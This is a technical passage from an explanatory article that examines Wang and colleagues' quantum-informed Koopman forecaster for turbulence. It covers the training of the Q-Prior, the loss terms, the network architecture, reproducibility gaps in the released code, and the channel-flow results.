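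L-BFGS converged most stably, which is a little surprising because noisy gradients can distort its estimate of the curvature. But the published comparison used M3 readout correction only with L-BFGS, not with Adam or COBYLA, so the correction may account for some of the improvement. The effect of moving to Garnet is also hard to isolate, because the team cut the number of bins at the same stage. The evidence supports the final combination of chip, bins, correction and optimiser better than it supports any one of these choices.

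Wang and colleagues trained the final set-up five times with different random seeds and report less than 5 percent variance in the MMD across the runs.

### Epochs, shots and hours

Wang and colleagues write in the journal's Methods section that training took 50 epochs. They give 400 to 500 epochs "across all simulations and experiments" in one passage of the preprint's supplement and 50 in another. The example commands in the code's README use 500 epochs for the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation and channel flow, and 300 for Kolmogorov flow. Perhaps 50 refers to the hardware and the larger numbers to the emulator, but the supplement's phrase "all simulations and experiments" covers both.

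The total number of shots is also unclear. Fifty epochs with one batch of 20,000 shots each would make a million shots, but 50 batches would hardly be enough to train 240 angles from a random start, since COBYLA needs 241 batches to build its first model. If each of the 50 updates used a full gradient, with two batches per angle, the total would be about 480 million shots.

Wang and colleagues report less than 11 hours of quantum time. Running 480 million shots in 11 hours requires about 12,000 per second, which is fast but possible for a superconducting chip, so the reported time is plausible for one circuit. It's much harder to explain if each of the 595 channel snapshots had its own circuit, because that would leave 67 seconds per circuit. Yet the storage table lists 2.0 megabytes for the Garnet version's full set of files, far more than the 2 kilobytes or so needed for a single set of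 240 angles.

Starting from angles already trained on an emulator would have saved a lot of time on the quantum processor. In the supplement, Wang and colleagues mention "pre-training" as a case where simulator gradients are available, but they don't say whether the Garnet circuit began this way. If it did, the quantum processor was refining a distribution that an ordinary computer had already learned.

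The number of shots per batch seems to matter less. In separate tests with 8,000 shots instead of 20,000, the final model's performance changed by less than 5 percent. Wang and colleagues conclude that an approximate Q-Prior is good enough. This is plausible given the four-bin example, where the estimate of the squared MMD would typically be within 0.0015 of the true 0.051 with 20,000 samples from each distribution, and within 0.0024 with 8,000. Both are accurate enough to show that the circuit needs adjusting. But 5 percent is not negligible when the largest reduction in velocity error they report for the whole method is about 17 percent. They also don't specify which measure of performance changed.

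### Why train the circuit only once?

Many hybrid methods place a quantum circuit inside a neural network. Every training example then has to pass through the circuit, and the network can't update until the quantum processor returns a result. The finished model also needs the processor each time it makes a prediction.

If training uses 80 percent of the 595 channel snapshots, the network processes 476 in each of its 500 epochs. A circuit inside the network would then have to process 238,000 inputs during training, each needing its own batch of shots, plus more shots for the gradients. A 1,000-step rollout would need another 1,000 circuit calls, one after another.

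QIML avoids these calls because its network uses the stored Q-Prior. Hardware faults can delay the first stage but can't interrupt the forecaster's training. According to IQM, the team had to switch to IQM's cloud service when the IQM machine at the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre in Munich had problems.

"Once" means one period of training, during which the quantum processor and ordinary computers exchanged results at every iteration. In one passage of the supplement, Wang and colleagues describe the quantum and classical parts of QIML as working in "a tightly coupled feedback loop". This contradicts their account of a Q-Prior that stays fixed while the network trains.

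Because the Q-Prior is fixed, the circuit cannot adjust to the forecaster's particular mistakes. Wang and colleagues attribute this separate training to the limits of today's small, noisy processors, and they propose a later version in which the circuit and the network are trained together.

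## How does the classical network forecast the next frame?

A Koopman network steps forward in time by multiplying by a matrix, which is a linear operation. Turbulence is nonlinear, but the method builds on the work of Bernard Koopman, who showed in 1931 that a nonlinear system can be described linearly through quantities measured from its state.

### A nonlinear system in linear form

Suppose two numbers change at each step by the rule

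new x = 0.9x, new y = 0.5y + 0.5x²

The square makes the rule nonlinear. But if we also keep track of a third number, s = x², its next value is simply 0.81s, and the rule becomes

new x = 0.9x, new y = 0.5y + 0.5s, new s = 0.81s

Every new value is now a weighted sum of the old ones, so one 3 × 3 matrix performs the step. Starting from x = 1, y = 0 and s = 1, multiplying by it twice takes y to 0.5 and then to 0.655, the same values the original rule gives. This is a step-by-step version of an example in *Course Correcting Koopman Representations* (Fathi, Gehring and colleagues, 2023).

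The Koopman operator K extends this idea to every quantity that depends on the state. If f moves a state x forward one step and g is any such quantity, then

(Kg)(x) = g(f(x))

so K turns g into its value one step later. As *Koopman operator learning using invertible neural networks* (2023) explains, K is linear even when f isn't, because the next value of a sum of quantities is the sum of their next values. But K acts on infinitely many quantities. A finite matrix can replace it exactly only if the next value of each chosen quantity is a weighted sum of the chosen quantities, as with x, y and s.

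The logistic map shows how this fails in a chaotic system. The next x is 4x − 4x², so the list has to include x². The next x² is 16x² − 32x³ + 16x⁴, which brings in x³ and x⁴, and the list never ends. Choosing quantities other than powers wouldn't help, because a finite matrix can only combine steady growth, decay and oscillation, while every quantity in a strongly chaotic system keeps fluctuating but gradually loses its correlation with its starting value. For turbulence, the matrix is therefore an approximation, and the network has to learn quantities for which the approximation is good.

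### From 4,096 values to 512 and back

Wang and colleagues list the layers of the network for two-dimensional frames, which they used for Kolmogorov flow and channel flow. A frame passes through these stages:

| Stage | Channels | Grid | Total values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input frame | 1 | 64 × 64 | 4,096 |
| Convolution | 32 | 64 × 64 | 131,072 |
| Encoder block, 2 layers | 64 | 32 × 32 | 65,536 |
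| Encoder block, 3 layers | 128 | 8 × 8 | 8,192 |
| Encoder block, 3 layers | 128 | 2 × 2 | 512 |
| Matrix step | – | – | 512 |
| Decoder block, 3 layers | 128 | 8 × 8 | 8,192 |
| Decoder block, 3 layers | 64 | 32 × 32 | 65,536 |
| Decoder block, 2 layers | 32 | 64 × 64 | 131,072 |
| Convolution | 1 | 64 × 64 | 4,096 |

The first convolution computes 32 numbers, called channels, at each grid point from the velocities around it. The encoder and decoder blocks are transformers, whose layers use attention. Attention updates each position with a weighted mix of information from other positions, so distant parts of the flow can affect each other. The encoder blocks also make the grid coarser, until it has 2 × 2 positions with 128 channels each. These 512 numbers are the code. After the matrix step, the decoder reverses the process and produces the next frame.

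The small example needed an extra quantity, and Fathi and colleagues note that codes in Koopman networks are typically much larger than the state. This code is only an eighth the size of the frame. A smaller code can still work because the flow visits only a tiny fraction of all possible frames. However, the decoder can't recover detail the encoder discarded, so it can only fill in what usually accompanies the detail the encoder kept.

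The single input channel fits Wang and colleagues' description of rollouts as "1-in-1-out", meaning one frame in and one frame out. But elsewhere in the supplement, they write that the network predicts from a history of past frames. A single frame is enough only if it determines the next one, as the Koopman formula assumes. In the channel slice, it doesn't, because fluid keeps entering from outside the slice.

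The network has 4,534,872 parameters. A 512 × 512 matrix accounts for 262,144 of them, or about 6 percent, so most of the network's capacity is in the nonlinear encoder and decoder. Wang and colleagues often quote a figure of fewer than 300 parameters, but that covers only the quantum circuit, and the forecaster is at least 15,000 times as large.

Wang and colleagues' equations contain one matrix, K, but their list of layers has three that act on the 512-number code, and only the third is labelled, as the "backward component". The same sequence of layers appears in the Kolmogorov flow network described in *Learning Chaos In A Linear Way* (Cheng, He and colleagues, 2025), a paper from another UCL-led team that also included Xue. That paper names all three matrices. The first handles the period when a flow is still settling towards its attractor, and the second handles the flow on the attractor.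 The third steps backwards in time and is used only in training. Wang and colleagues don't explain whether their three layers have the same roles.

### Preserving length

The training objective includes a penalty that pushes K towards preserving the length of every code:

L_unitary = ‖KᵀK − I‖²

Here Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns swapped, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves every code unchanged. The squared double bars mean the sum of the squares of all the entries. The penalty is zero when K is orthogonal (or unitary, if its entries can be complex), which means it acts as a rotation or reflection. For example, the matrix with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) turns the code (3, 4) into (−1.4, 4.8), and both have length 5.

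Small departures from this matter because they compound. If K makes the code 1.001 times as long at each step, and the rollout only multiplies by K, the code is 2.7 times as long after 1,000 steps. A factor of 1.01 makes it about 21,000 times as long. A factor of 0.99 shrinks it to 0.00004 of its original length, which removes nearly all the variation the code represented.

The penalty also has a theoretical basis. The size of a quantity g can be defined as its root mean square under the invariant measure. A state drawn from this measure has the same distribution one step later, so g(f(x)) has the same root mean square as g(x). The Koopman operator, which maps g(x) to g(f(x)), therefore preserves size. *Physics-Informed Probabilistic Learning of Linear Embeddings of Non-linear Dynamics With Guaranteed Stability* (Pan and Duraisamy, 2019) likewise notes that the operator is unitary for measure-preserving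 systems.

But this is a statement about averages. In the logistic map, the average of x² over the invariant measure is always 3/8, while x² itself varies between 0 and 1. The penalty instead penalizes K for changing the length of any individual code. That stricter condition follows from the theory only if the 512 quantities form a closed set, are uncorrelated and have equal mean squares, and no term in the published objective requires any of this.

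The penalty is also soft, so it discourages stretching but doesn't rule it out. If K stretched all 512 directions by a factor of 1.001, the penalty would be only about 0.002, and for a single direction it would be 0.000004. Training could easily produce such a K if it made the next frame slightly more accurate. Pan and Duraisamy instead build stability into the structure of the matrix, so no choice of parameters can make it unstable.

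The penalty may not always have been present. Wang and colleagues include it, with a fixed weight of 1, in the total loss formula in the main text and in one in the supplement. They leave it out of two other total loss formulas in the supplement, including the one they call final.

### What came from earlier work

For the unitarity condition, Wang and colleagues cite a textbook on ergodic theory, the 2012 paper *Applied Koopmanism* and Cheng and colleagues' paper. The main ingredients also predate Cheng and colleagues' network. Fathi and colleagues describe a 2020 method that trained forward and backward matrices together, and a 2023 method that used an extra loss to push the matrix towards orthogonality.

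Cheng and colleagues wanted a network that would reproduce a chaotic system's long-run statistics without a statistical target. They reasoned that if the matrix had the right mathematical properties, training on single steps would be enough. QIML reuses their architecture and unitarity penalty but adds a statistical target. The two papers may also share data, since both describe a Kuramoto-Sivashinsky dataset with 1,200 trajectories, 2,000 time steps and 512 grid points.

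Cheng and colleagues tested how much the penalty helps on the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation by varying its weight. They compared the long-run distribution of the forecasts with the true one using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. The divergence was 137 without the penalty, 6.6 at a weight of 0.5 and 48 at a weight of 1. The error after 100 steps was also lowest at 0.5. Wang and colleagues' weight of 1 isn't directly comparable with these weights, because they square the penalty and combine it with different terms.

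Those other terms are an important difference between the two methods. Write φ for the encoder, ψ for the decoder and u_t for the frame at step t. For flow on the attractor, Cheng and colleagues train their network to satisfy three conditions besides the penalty:

- Kφ(u_t) should match φ(u_{t+1}), so the matrix really does advance the code.
- The backward matrix should take φ(u_{t+1}) back to φ(u_t).
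- ψ(φ(u_t)) should match u_t, so decoding undoes encoding.

Wang and colleagues' published objective contains none of these. It has only the statistical terms, the unitarity penalty and the error in the decoded forecast, ‖ψ(Kφ(u_t)) − u_{t+1}‖².

Any network of this form can bring the penalty to zero without changing its forecasts if the encoder does the multiplication by K and the identity matrix replaces K. A sufficiently flexible encoder could learn to do this, so the penalty may affect how the network divides the computation between the encoder and the matrix more than what it forecasts. Cheng and colleagues' first condition rules this out, because with the identity matrix in the middle, successive frames would need identical codes.

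### Decoding and encoding at every step

The two methods also make their rollouts differently. Cheng and colleagues encode the starting frame once, multiply the code by the matrix repeatedly, and decode only to get the output. If the matrix preserves length, the code's length stays the same throughout the rollout.

In QIML, each predicted frame becomes the next input, so the network decodes the code and then encodes the result again at every step:

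û_{t+1} = ψ(Kφ(û_t))

where the hats mark predictions. A perfectly orthogonal K controls only one of the three operations in this loop. If decoding and re-encoding together made the code 1 percent longer each time, it would be 2.7 times as long after 100 steps. The example of a factor of 1.001 growing to 2.7 over 1,000 steps therefore explains why unitarity matters in Cheng and colleagues' rollouts better than it explains stability in QIML.

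Re-encoding does have advantages. *Learning the Koopman Operator using Attention Free Transformers* (2026) notes that a rollout that stays in the code often drifts away from the codes that correspond to realistic states. Its method detects this drift and re-encodes to correct it. Fathi and colleagues found that re-encoding at intervals made long forecasts more accurate on nearly all their small test systems, including a chaotic one. The exception was the system behind the example with x, y and s, where the linear description is exact. But they also found that errors can build up much faster when a model re-encodes at every step, as QIML does, than when it only multiplies by the matrix.

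Passing through the nonlinear decoder and encoder at every step also allows small differences to grow, as they do in a real chaotic flow. Repeatedly applying a matrix that preserves length wouldn't allow this, because such a matrix also preserves the distance between any two codes. Two nearly identical starting codes would stay equally close forever. With 512-number codes, the resulting rollout would be a combination of at most 256 fixed frequencies, which can look irregular for a long time but isn't chaotic.

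Neither kind of rollout guarantees that the frames have the right statistics. The codes (3, 4) and (5, 0) have the same length, but the decoder could turn them into frames with very different velocities. A forecast that froze on a single frame would also have a code of constant length. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that preserving statistics in the code doesn't guarantee the right statistics in the physical flow, so they add the Q-Prior to the training objective.

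## How does the learned distribution steer the network's training?

During the network's training, the Q-Prior is a fixed list of probabilities, one for each velocity bin if the histogram account is right. After each prediction, the training program sorts the predicted velocities into the same bins and adds a penalty for any mismatch with the Q-Prior.

### The full objective

Training adjusts the network to reduce the total loss, a sum of up to five terms. In the table, u is a true frame, û a predicted one, q the histogram of predicted velocities and p the Q-Prior.

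| Term | Formula | Weight | In the main text | In the supplement's final formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-frame error | ‖û_{t+1} − u_{t+1}‖² | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Unitarity | ‖KᵀK − I‖² | 1 | Yes | No |
| KL divergence | Σ q(b) ln(q(b)/p(b)) | λ_KL | Yes | Yes |
| MMD | Squared MMD between q and p | λ_MMD | Yes | Yes |
| Peak | ‖TopK(q) − TopK(p)‖² | λ_peak | No | Yes |

No formula in the preprint contains all five terms. Wang and colleagues used the peak term for channel flow, but the only formula that includes it has no unitarity term, so they may not have used both.

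The definitions of these terms also suggest that the Q-Prior is a histogram of velocities. The supplement defines q as "the empirical velocity distribution obtained from the prediction", and TopK picks the fullest bins "from both histograms".

### One batch of training

Algorithm 1 in the preprint sets out the training procedure. The program works through the training data in small batches and repeats these steps for each one:

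1. Take pairs of consecutive true frames, u_t and u_{t+1}.
2. Have the network predict û_{t+1} from u_t.
3. Sort the predicted velocities into the histogram q.
4. Calculate the next-frame error and the unitarity penalty.
5. Compare q with the Q-Prior, using the KL divergence and the MMD.
6. Add up the terms with their weights.
7. Work out how the total would change with each of the network's parameters, and adjust them all slightly to reduce it.

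The last step uses Adam, the optimiser that also trained the emulated circuits.

Only the next-frame error depends on the true next frame. The statistical terms would have the same value for a completely different predicted frame with the same mix of velocities. Every input in Algorithm 1 is a true frame, so training never includes a rollout.

### How the KL term works

In the KL divergence, a bin adds to the sum if it holds a larger share of the predicted velocities than the Q-Prior assigns to it, and subtracts from the sum if it holds a smaller share, but the total is never negative.

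Suppose the Q-Prior over four bins is (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05), which puts 10 percent of velocities in the two extreme bins. A prediction with no extreme velocities, (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0), receives a penalty of ln(0.5/0.45), or 0.105. A uniform prediction, with 0.25 in every bin, receives a penalty of 0.511.

The order of the two distributions matters. Wang and colleagues put the prediction first, so bins that the prediction leaves empty contribute nothing. With the Q-Prior first, each bin would contribute p(b) ln(p(b)/q(b)), which is infinite for any bin that is empty in the prediction but not in the Q-Prior. The table compares the two orders and also gives the squared MMD for the kernel from the earlier four-bin example.

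| Predicted histogram | KL, prediction first | KL, Q-Prior first | Squared MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremes lost: (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.105 | Infinite | 0.006 |
| Extremes doubled: (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.044 | 0.037 | 0.006 |
| Uniform: (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.511 | 0.368 | 0.091 |

In the order that Wang and colleagues chose, the penalty for losing variability is limited. A prediction that drops the rarest 10 percent of velocities and keeps the rest in proportion receives a penalty of 0.105, however extreme the missing values were. The penalty for dropping the rarest 1 percent is only 0.01.

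This fits what happened when they used the KL divergence as the only statistical term. The predictions matched the overall shape of the distribution, but training often settled on a "low-variance mean-field solution", a smoothed flow that lacks local and fine-scale structure. They describe this result but give no figures for it.

The order of the KL divergence is probably only part of the explanation. In the table, the KL penalty is larger for losing the extremes than for doubling them, so it does discourage lost variability to some extent. The next-frame error, however, favors smoothing when the next frame is uncertain. Suppose a velocity is equally likely to be +1 or −1 in the next frame, and nothing in the current frame indicates which. Guessing +1 or −1 gives an average squared error of 2, while predicting 0, a value that never occurs, gives an error of 1. The channel slice has this kind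 of uncertainty because fluid enters it from outside. The limited KL penalty may have been too weak to outweigh the benefit of smoothing.

### What do MMD and the peak term add?

The KL divergence and the MMD both depend on the whole histogram, and each is zero only for a perfect match. Wang and colleagues, however, describe the KL term as dealing with low-order differences and added the MMD to match "higher-order statistics". Any higher-order statistics here are finer features of the distribution of one velocity at one point, such as its skew, not relationships between points.

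The KL divergence ignores the distance between bins, so reordering the bins of both histograms in the same way would not change it. The MMD, as in the circuit's training, is smaller when predicted velocities fall in bins close to the correct ones than when they fall far away. It also remains finite when a predicted velocity falls in a bin that is empty in the Q-Prior.

If a 15-qubit Q-Prior were estimated from 20,000 shots, at least 12,768 of its 32,768 bins would be empty, and a single predicted velocity in one of them would make the KL divergence infinite. A common fix is to add a small constant to every bin. An emulator can also avoid the problem by calculating exact probabilities. Wang and colleagues don't specify how they handled it.

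The MMD doesn't specifically correct lost variability, however. In the table, its penalty is the same small amount for losing the extremes as for doubling them, and 16 times as large for the uniform prediction. With the KL divergence, the penalty for the uniform prediction is only about five times that for losing the extremes. Adding the MMD strengthens the overall push towards the Q-Prior, but this example doesn't suggest that it would be especially good at preventing a smoothed flow. A different kernel could change the numbers, and the preprint doesn't specify which kernel the model uses. DySLIM, an earlier method for training forecasters to preserve invariant statistics, inspired the combination of the two terms.

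The peak term compares the fullest bins of the two histograms. Wang and colleagues don't give the number of bins or make clear whether the term compares only how full they are or also where they lie. If it compares only how full they are, and uses the top two bins, the penalty for losing the extremes in the four-bin example is 2 × (0.5 − 0.45)² = 0.005. A prediction of (0.45, 0.05, 0.05, 0.45) gets no penalty, although its peaks are in the wrong places. On that reading, the term mainly penalizes peaks that are too tall or too flat, and their positions depend on the KL divergence and MMD.

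### Making a histogram trainable

An ordinary histogram can't guide this kind of training because its counts have a rate of change of zero almost everywhere. A small change in a predicted velocity leaves the counts unchanged unless the velocity crosses into another bin, in which case they jump by one. The KL term could then be part of the total loss and have no effect on the network.

The usual solution is a soft histogram, in which each value counts partly towards several bins. If two neighbouring bins are centred at 0 and 1, a velocity of 0.3 might count 0.7 towards the first and 0.3 towards the second. Raising the velocity to 0.31 changes these shares to 0.69 and 0.31, so the optimiser can calculate the effect of a small adjustment. The MMD can also be calculated without bins, by applying a smooth kernel directly to the predicted velocities.

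In the journal article, Wang and colleagues describe the Q-Prior as "a differentiable constraint", so they must have used a smooth method. Neither the preprint nor the public code's README specifies which one.

The KL divergence also depends on how many velocities are in the histogram. One two-dimensional frame has 4,096, which can fill at most an eighth of the 32,768 bins, so even a perfectly predicted frame can't match the Q-Prior. If all the bins were equally likely under the Q-Prior, the frame's KL divergence would be at least ln 8, or 2.08, about 20 times the penalty for losing the extremes in the four-bin example. Pooling velocities from many frames would reduce this mismatch.

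Pooling would also avoid penalizing the network for correct predictions. Suppose a flow alternates between quiet frames, with the histogram (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0), and active ones, with (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1). Its long-run average is exactly the Q-Prior in the table. If the program checks each frame separately, a network that predicts both kinds correctly is still penalized on every frame. It could avoid the penalty by giving every frame the average histogram, but that would erase the real difference between quiet and active frames. If the program pools equal numbers of both kinds, correct predictions incur no penalty. Algorithm 1 calculates q within each batch, but Wang and colleagues don't specify whether q covers one frame or the whole batch, or how large the batches are.

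Wang and colleagues also don't publish the weights λ_KL and λ_MMD, which they chose "empirically" to balance accuracy against long-term consistency. Even with those values, a reader would need to know the scale of the next-frame error. The formula adds up the squared errors at every point, but they call the result a mean squared error. For a frame of 4,096 points, the sum is 4,096 times the mean, so the same weight would have a very different effect depending on which they used.

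### From the circuit to the training script

The public code keeps the quantum and classical stages separate. For the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, Wang and colleagues provide one script that trains the circuits and another that processes the saved circuits. The network's training script then loads the Q-Prior as a stored array. For fifteen qubits, the array would contain 32,768 probabilities and take about 262 kilobytes in double precision. The program makes no quantum calls after this point, so it would work the same way with an array from any other source.

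Wang and colleagues describe the training code as complete, and they have put the flow data for all three systems on Zenodo, a public research archive. But the README shows that the code won't run from start to finish without editing:

- The file locations are fixed inside the training scripts, so users have to change those lines by hand to load their own data or Q-Prior.
- The Kuramoto-Sivashinsky circuits are saved in one folder, and the next script looks for them in another.
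- The location of the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky Q-Prior is only a placeholder, and the list of files to download contains flow data but no Q-Priors.
- The README gives a processing command for the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation but not for the other two flows.

The README includes warnings about the first three of these, except for the missing Q-Priors. A determined researcher could work around all of them, but retraining a circuit will produce a somewhat different Q-Prior from the published one.

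Some settings also differ from the paper. The example command for Kolmogorov flow uses 15 qubits instead of the paper's ten. This may not be a typo, because the Kolmogorov training script loads a Q-Prior file with 15 in its name. If that file produced the published results, its histogram probably had 32,768 bins instead of 1,024. The example commands for the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation use 500 trajectories, but the paper's storage calculation counts 1,200. The README labels the channel-flow command "Taylor–Green / TCF", although a Taylor-Green flow consists of decaying vortices, not flow through a channel.

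The README's commands have no options for setting the loss weights, so anyone reproducing the balance between the terms would have to get the values from the training scripts or the researchers.

### Why would a one-step penalty stabilise a long forecast?

The penalty applies to single steps from true frames, while the tests use rollouts of up to 1,000 steps. There is a good theoretical reason why the penalty could still help with long rollouts. The true frames used in training follow the flow's invariant measure, at least approximately. If the network's predictions from them follow that measure exactly, the second step of a rollout starts from frames with the right distribution and produces frames with the right distribution, as does every later step.

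In their later paper, Wang and colleagues also treat the distribution of states as the target for long forecasts. They add that a rollout's drift away from the attractor doesn't show up in ordinary pointwise error scores.

In the logistic map, a statistical penalty can reveal a fault that adds little to the next-frame error. The faulty rule, with 3.83 in place of 4, never produces a value above 0.9575, while the true map spends about 13 percent of its steps there. With ten equal bins, the KL divergence after one step from true values is 0.008, while the mean squared error is only 0.0007. With equal weights, the KL term would therefore do more than the squared error to push training toward the correct rule, which brings both terms to zero.

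But the theoretical argument holds only if the full distribution of frames matches, and the Q-Prior covers only the histogram of individual velocities. A predicted frame can therefore match the Q-Prior and still be unlike any training input.

The match would also have to be almost exact. If each step puts up to 0.1 percent of the probability on the wrong frames, the total error after n steps can reach n times that. After 1,000 steps this limit is 100 percent, so the argument no longer guarantees anything. A forecaster that tends to return to the attractor after small errors would do much better, but neither the KL term nor the MMD requires this.

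A simple example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose a velocity fluctuates around zero with a standard deviation of 1 and a bell-shaped distribution. Its next value is 0.99 times its current value plus a small random change that the network can't predict. The network minimizes its next-frame error by multiplying the current value by 0.99. Repeating this 1,000 times shrinks any starting value to almost zero.

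Using a factor of 1 instead would avoid the shrinkage, and it would raise the mean squared error only from 0.0199 to 0.0200. The next-frame error hardly distinguishes a forecast that fades away from one that doesn't, which is why even a modest extra penalty can make a difference. If training minimises the mean squared error plus λ_KL times the KL divergence, the best factor depends on λ_KL as follows:

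| λ_KL | Best factor per step | Share of the starting value left after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.004% |
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 0.9991 | 40% |
| 100 | 0.9999 | 91% |

The fading forecast resembles one of the failures the method is meant to prevent. Coveney told the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre (LRZ) in an interview that the predictions of ordinary machine-learning models eventually drift or "collapse to an unphysical static state". The example suggests that the Q-Prior could delay such a collapse, but only if its weight is large enough.

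Wang and colleagues compared rollouts from networks trained with and without the Q-Prior terms, and found that those with the Q-Prior were closer to the true statistics on all three flows. This supports the claim that the added terms help. The team attributes the improvement to the Q-Prior guiding the Koopman matrix towards "a physically consistent and stable long-term dynamic", but the comparison doesn't test that explanation. The statistical terms affect the encoder, matrix and decoder together, and the preprint includes no measurements of which part changed. It also includes no numerical results from removing the KL, MMD and peak terms one at a time or varying their weights.

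The later paper offers some indirect support. Wang and colleagues applied a Q-Prior to weather forecasting with ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather. The Q-Prior kept a Koopman rollout from collapsing onto a static average field, and most of the improvement across their tests came from simple, low-order statistics. However, that Q-Prior included the joint behaviour of pairs of locations, which the earlier method's histogram leaves out.

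### Errors that leave the histogram unchanged

The forecast in the last row of the table keeps 91 percent of its starting value but never fluctuates. A set of such forecasts from many starting values would have almost the right histogram at every step but no realistic motion. The same is true of a full flow that freezes on a typical frame. The statistical terms are also the same whether a flow evolves at the right speed, at half that speed, or backwards in time. If the histogram records only speeds and not signed velocities, reversing the direction of flow doesn't change the terms either.

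These terms also don't penalize errors of position. In a periodic system such as the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, sliding the whole pattern along the line changes neither the histogram nor the energy spectrum. Yet Wang and colleagues report that the stripes the waves form in a plot of position against time gradually drifted out of place without the Q-Prior, and that the Q-Prior made them line up much better. The penalty can't have corrected that drift directly. It may have led training to a more accurate rule, which then kept the stripes in place, but comparing results with and without the Q-Prior can't establish this.

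The next-frame error does penalise all of these mistakes when they are large enough to show in one step. If the network predicts a frozen flow, for instance, the error equals the real change between frames. The objective can still miss a mistake that is small in one step, doesn't change the histogram and grows when the network repeats it, such as a slight sideways drift. It also can't detect when a network predicts well from true frames but badly from its own slightly wrong ones, because Algorithm 1 never uses the network's predictions as its input.

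## What happened on turbulent channel flow?

Channel flow is the only one of the three tests that used a Q-Prior from a quantum processor. It is also the only one for which Wang and colleagues give no percentage improvement over the plain Koopman network, and most of the evidence from this test is visual. The headline figures in their abstract both come from the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, where the Q-Prior reduced the velocity error by 17.25 percent and the error in the energy spectrum by 29.36 percent.

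### Forecasting a slice

In a channel flow, a steady force drives fluid between two parallel walls. The fluid is still at the walls and moves fastest in the middle. The friction Reynolds number is the distance from a wall to the centre, measured in "wall units", whose length depends on the viscosity and the drag at the wall. Here it is 180, a common benchmark for relatively weak turbulence.

The forecasts are meant to serve as inflow for larger simulations. An engineer simulating one section of a duct has to specify the flow entering it at every moment. If that inflow is a steady average profile, it contains no eddies, and the turbulence needs a long stretch of duct to develop. A second full simulation could supply the eddies, but it would take a lot of computation. A network that generates an endless, realistic sequence of slices would take less, and the sequence wouldn't have to match any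 particular real flow.

Even a perfect network couldn't predict the next frame exactly from one slice, because the equation for the velocity u contains the term u ∂u/∂x, where x points along the channel. That term depends on the fluid just upstream and downstream of the slice.

A three-dimensional simulation needs all three components of the incoming velocity, but the network that Wang and colleagues describe takes in and returns only one number per grid point. They call that number the velocity magnitude in the text and the streamwise velocity (the component along the channel) in a figure caption. They show a picture of the generated inflow but give no measurements from a larger simulation that used it, so how well it works as inflow is untested.

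### The reference data

The team generated the data with the lattice Boltzmann method, which tracks groups of imaginary particles on a grid. Write f_i for the amount of fluid at a point that is moving in direction i. In each time step, every group moves to the next point in its direction, and collisions push the mixture towards a local equilibrium:

f_i(x + c_i, t + 1) = f_i(x, t) − (1/τ)(f_i(x, t) − f_i^eq(x, t)) + F_i

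Here c_i is the step to the neighbouring point, F_i is the driving force and τ is a relaxation time that sets the viscosity (not the Lyapunov time). The sum of the f_i gives the fluid's density, and the sum weighted by direction gives its momentum.

The simulated channel was 1,024 grid cells long, 192 high and 192 wide. The fluid started at rest, with a solid block in its path to stir it up. After the flow passed through the channel 50 times, the team removed the block and waited another 50 passes before recording the slice halfway along. They ran three independent simulations.

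Wang and colleagues describe the simulations as large eddy simulations, in which an extra viscosity represents the effect of eddies too small for the grid. But they say in the caption to their main channel results that the ground truth came from direct numerical simulation (DNS), which resolves every eddy. The difference probably matters little here. *Benchmark dataset Turbulent Channel Flow for Chaos Meets Attention* (He, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives a relaxation time of 0.5025 for a dataset with the same solver, Reynolds number and slice size. With that value, the extra viscosity at the wall, where the average shear is strongest, is only about 3.5 percent of the fluid's own.

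The two datasets may be the same. He and colleagues list 240 trajectories, split 80:10:10 like the data for QIML. If each has 595 snapshots, the number in Wang and colleagues' storage calculation, the total is 142,800. That fits the "140k snapshots" that *Chaos Meets Attention* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports for its channel-flow dataset. The 595 snapshots would then be a single trajectory, and the forecaster may have trained on many more.

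Wang and colleagues checked the simulation against published DNS results. The average velocity at each height agreed well, as did the typical size of the fluctuations in all three directions, including a peak about 15 wall units from the wall. This check covers the full simulation, not the reduced frames used for forecasting. On the 64 × 64 grid, each cell is 5.6 wall units high, so the peak lies less than three cells from the wall and the network receives only a coarse version of it.

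It's also unclear how much time a rollout covers. The team mentions a time step of 0.02 seconds and "800 timesteps" but doesn't explain how either relates to the time between frames. It also gives no Lyapunov time for this flow.

### With and without the Q-Prior

The main comparison is between 1,000-step rollouts from three versions of the Koopman network. The first had no prior, the second was trained with the Q-Prior from the 15-qubit emulated circuit, and the third was trained with the Q-Prior from the 10-qubit circuit on the quantum processor. The table summarises Wang and colleagues' descriptions of the results.

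| Measure | No prior | Emulated Q-Prior | Hardware Q-Prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-averaged velocity field | Small-scale noise, smooth gradients missing | Close match | Close match |
| Energy spectrum | Wrong at small scales | Better at all scales | Better at all scales |
| Turbulent kinetic energy | Near zero | Structure recovered | Structure recovered |
| Velocity error map | Peaks above 10% | Mostly below 4% | Lower and smoother still |
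| Velocity distribution | Peak has wrong position and height | Nearly exact | Peak too low and slightly shifted |
| Average velocity at each height | Match | Match | Match |

Turbulent kinetic energy is the most revealing measure. For a single velocity component, it is half the average squared difference between the velocity at a point and its time average there. If the velocity at some point alternates between 9 and 11, its average is 10 and its turbulent kinetic energy is 0.5. A forecast that freezes at 11 has an average of 11 and zero turbulent kinetic energy.

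The same example explains the noise in the averaged field. In a real flow, the fluctuations at each point cancel out over time and leave a smooth average. In a frozen forecast they never cancel, so the average retains whatever small-scale pattern the forecast froze on. The noisy average and the missing turbulent energy are probably two symptoms of one failure. (In the abstract, Wang and colleagues write that predictions without the Q-Prior "become unstable", which could suggest that they blow up. Their results show almost the opposite.)

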